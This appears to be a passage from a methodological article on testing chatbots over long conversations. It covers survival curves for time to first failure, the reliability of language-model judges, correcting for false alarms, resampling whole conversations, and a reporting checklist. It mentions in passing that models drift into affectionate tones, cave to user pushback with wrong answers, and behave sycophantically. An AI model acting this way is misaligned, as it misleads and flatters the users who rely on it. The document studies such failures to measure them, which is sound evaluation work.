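| Practical | 70 | 4 | 28 | 38 | 1 | 8% |
| Affectionate | 30 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 11 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 12 | 28% |

Weighting the two group estimates by 70% and 30% gives 24% instead of 28%. The assumption now has to hold only within each group. The groups should be based on the opening messages, because a chat that turns affectionate at turn 30 has already lasted 30 turns.

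In a simulated test, the tester can avoid the problem by running every conversation to the same limit and recording when the simulated user first tries to leave.

### What survival curves show

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, presented at ICLR 2026) is the largest application of this method to language models. The researchers ran 84,540 trials of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose to wait or to eat, and eating ended the trial. They tested eight models, all now old, and varied the character the model was assigned, whether it saw what others did, and whether it had to question itself before choosing.

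About one run in six ended early, and more than a third of those ended at the first step. The curves showed differences between models that a single failure rate would have hidden. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had a low risk throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B had a second rise in risk late in the task.

Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated the *hazard*, the chance of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at each step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference. Eating may not always be a failure, since a model that plays an impatient child may be following its instructions well.

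Every run that did not fail reached step 20, so no run was censored earlier, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate at that step equals the share of runs that had not failed. The study shows how risk can vary over time, but it therefore does not test the method on conversations that users leave early. The task was also a series of choices between two fixed phrases, which is very different from a dialogue about loneliness.

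*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to pushback. Nine models answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, and the analysis measured how long they lasted before their first wrong answer. The researchers concluded that abrupt changes between user messages raised the risk of a wrong answer, while drift accumulated over the conversation lowered it. Yet the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift failed at a median of 4.2 rounds, earlier than the low-risk group. Part of the apparent protection may be an artefact, because one of their statistical models summarises drift over the whole conversation, and a conversation that survives longer has more time to accumulate it. A predictor of failure at turn 20 should use only data from before turn 20.

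The chosen limit also affects what a test finds. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) had models write stories over 20 steps and recorded the first contradiction in each. Stopping at step 10 would have missed 37% of these first contradictions in one group of models and 56% in the other.

### One reply or the whole transcript

Few testers can read thousands of long conversations, so most use a language model as the judge. The judge can grade each reply with some earlier messages for context, or read the whole transcript and give one verdict.

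Grading replies one at a time shows where the first failure occurred, which survival analysis requires. But a judge that sees only a few messages can miss gradual change. If the bookkeeper's model becomes slightly more affectionate with every reply, each reply may seem normal next to the one before it. A judge with the whole transcript can compare turn 60 with turn 2, though it may overlook a single bad reply in the middle. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) uses both methods, grading each turn within a five-turn window and then grading the full conversation separately.

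Evidence on whole-transcript judges is mixed, and the results depend heavily on the question the judges are given. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a judge scored whether speakers kept to their assigned roles, among other things. A second judge's scores differed from the first's by 0.04 on average and put the models in the same order. However, both judges came from Anthropic, so they may miss the same problems.

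*DistressBench* (2026) had less success with a broader question, asking raters whether single replies in conversations about distress were safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and whether they were fit to send. The raters' agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05), so it dropped the measure. But in *ConvoDrift* (2026), annotators who saw whole conversations agreed fairly well on whether the tone had drifted (an alpha of 0.76).

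*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate on longer texts in some datasets but not in others, and in one dataset some judges were more accurate on longer texts. Those texts were not long conversations, so a tester still has to check the judge on transcripts as long as those in the test.

Such checks are easier when the judge has to cite evidence. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations about adolescent mental health, the judge must give the numbers of the messages that support its verdict. A person can then go straight to, say, turn 42 of a 60-turn conversation instead of rereading all of it.

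### How far to trust the judge

For the donated logs, Moore and colleagues showed their judge one message and the three before it. They compared its labels with the majority label of three human raters on 560 messages and found a Cohen's kappa of .566. Agreement among the humans was only slightly higher, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of .613, so the humans also disagreed with each other often.

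These averages hide differences between behaviours. Two researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Because they reviewed only flagged messages, they could not find any that the judge had missed.

An agreement figure also applies only to the judge, prompt and amount of context used to measure it. *DelusionEval* cites the same .566 but uses a different model as the judge and shows it all the earlier messages in each excerpt, so that judge's agreement with people could be higher or lower.

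Changing the judge can change the result. In *SAFE-Teen*, the clinicians' majority ratings agreed more with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (alpha 0.66) than with GPT-6.1 Sol (0.51), though each figure rests on fewer than 60 ratings. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), people recorded far more safety events than either model judge did, so the human scores on two safety measures were more than three times as high. The number of turns needed to recover was the most volatile measure, and the human annotators also disagreed about it.

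Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how strongly judges' errors correlate, along with their accuracy, their biases and how easily others can audit their verdicts.

Some of the disagreement comes from the material. Five people labelled each conversation turn in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those items, a model judge matched them 93% of the time when it gave a yes-or-no answer and 63% when it used a graded scale. The judge did worse on items where people disagreed. *aipsy-judge* (2026) warns that high agreement can also be uninformative, because raters who give nearly everything the top score will agree whether or not they can spot a failure.

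#### False alarms add up

A judge's small error rate matters more in long conversations. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies, independently of one another. It will find at least one "failure" in 10% of flawless conversations with five replies and in 45% of those with 30. A plot of failures against length would rise steeply even if the model never failed. False alarms also make the first failure appear too early, which distorts survival curves.

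To correct for such errors, people should check replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies, and people confirm that 120 of those are failures. They then read 400 randomly chosen replies from the other 9,800 and find two failures. This suggests that the judge missed about 49, for a total of 169 failures, or 1.7% of replies instead of the 2% the judge flagged. But two failures in 400 are compatible with anywhere from about 6 to 176 missed failures, so people would need to read many more replies to correct the rate precisely.

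### Why 3,000 replies are not 3,000 independent observations

Replies in one conversation share a user, a subject and a history, so they tend to resemble one another. Standard formulas treat replies as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

Suppose 100 conversations contain 3,000 replies, of which 60 fail. The failure rate is 2%, and the usual formula, which treats replies as independent, gives a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.5%. If all 60 failures came from just six conversations, with ten in each, that interval is too narrow.

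The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data, can take this into account. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) applies it to whole conversations. For a failure rate, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the replies in each drawn conversation and recalculate the failure rate.
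3. Repeat this at least 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the six bad conversations, this gives an interval of about 0.7% to 3.7%, three times as wide as the first. The same procedure works for a Kaplan–Meier estimate. It doesn't work when there are no failures, because every draw then gives zero. In that case, the tester should use the rule of three instead.

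The draw has to match how the data arose. If some people contributed several conversations, the tester should draw people first and then conversations. Moore and colleagues do this for *DelusionEval*, where each of the 18 participants supplied between 3 and 99 excerpts. They also repeated the main comparisons leaving out each participant in turn, and the differences kept the same direction. If the tester continued each prefix many times, the tester should draw prefixes.

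A failure rate pooled across all turns gives a 60-turn conversation ten times the weight of a six-turn one. Computing a rate for each conversation and then averaging those rates gives them equal weight. Resampling does not change either weighting. Evaluators should report which method they used.

When two models are tested on the same scenarios, the tester should use the same scenarios for both in each resample and calculate the difference between their scores. This removes variation caused by some scenarios being harder than others. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compares its conditions this way, and notes that its intervals leave out the randomness in a model's responses. Including that randomness requires running each scenario several times.

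A ranking can stay the same even when the intervals widen. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research proposals rather than dialogues, resampling related items together widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the order of the models. But the top three models in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored 0.627, 0.624 and 0.620, each with an interval about 0.04 wide, so their order means little.

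### A reporting checklist

A report should also show how much the result depends on the test's components. *TurnFlow* replaced its simulator and its judge separately. Switching to either of two other simulators changed each model's pass rate by at most four percentage points. When other models extracted the evidence for its verdicts, 92% to 96% of the extractions agreed. Pulipaka and colleagues found that rates of sycophancy barely changed across three simulators but their second measure did, so checking how the simulator affects one outcome does not show how it affects the others.

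| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Population | The product, interface, language and dates; which conversations the sample leaves out; whether the result describes replies, conversations or people |
| Source of the paths | Logs, scripts or written scenarios, with their dates; how many branches the test tried and which ones it kept |
| Simulator | The model, version and instructions; how closely it resembles real users; the results with at least one other simulator |
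| Length distribution | The median, the range and the limit in turns; how many conversations ended early, and why |
| Controls | Results for the same final message without a prefix and after a neutral prefix of equal length; the number of repeated runs |
| Outcome | The definition of a failure, the severity cutoff and the time allowed for recovery, all fixed before the test |
| Judge validation | The model, instructions and context; agreement with people for each behaviour; errors among both flagged and unflagged replies |
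| Rates | Weighted and unweighted rates, each with an interval from resampling whole conversations; the number of failures in each stratum |
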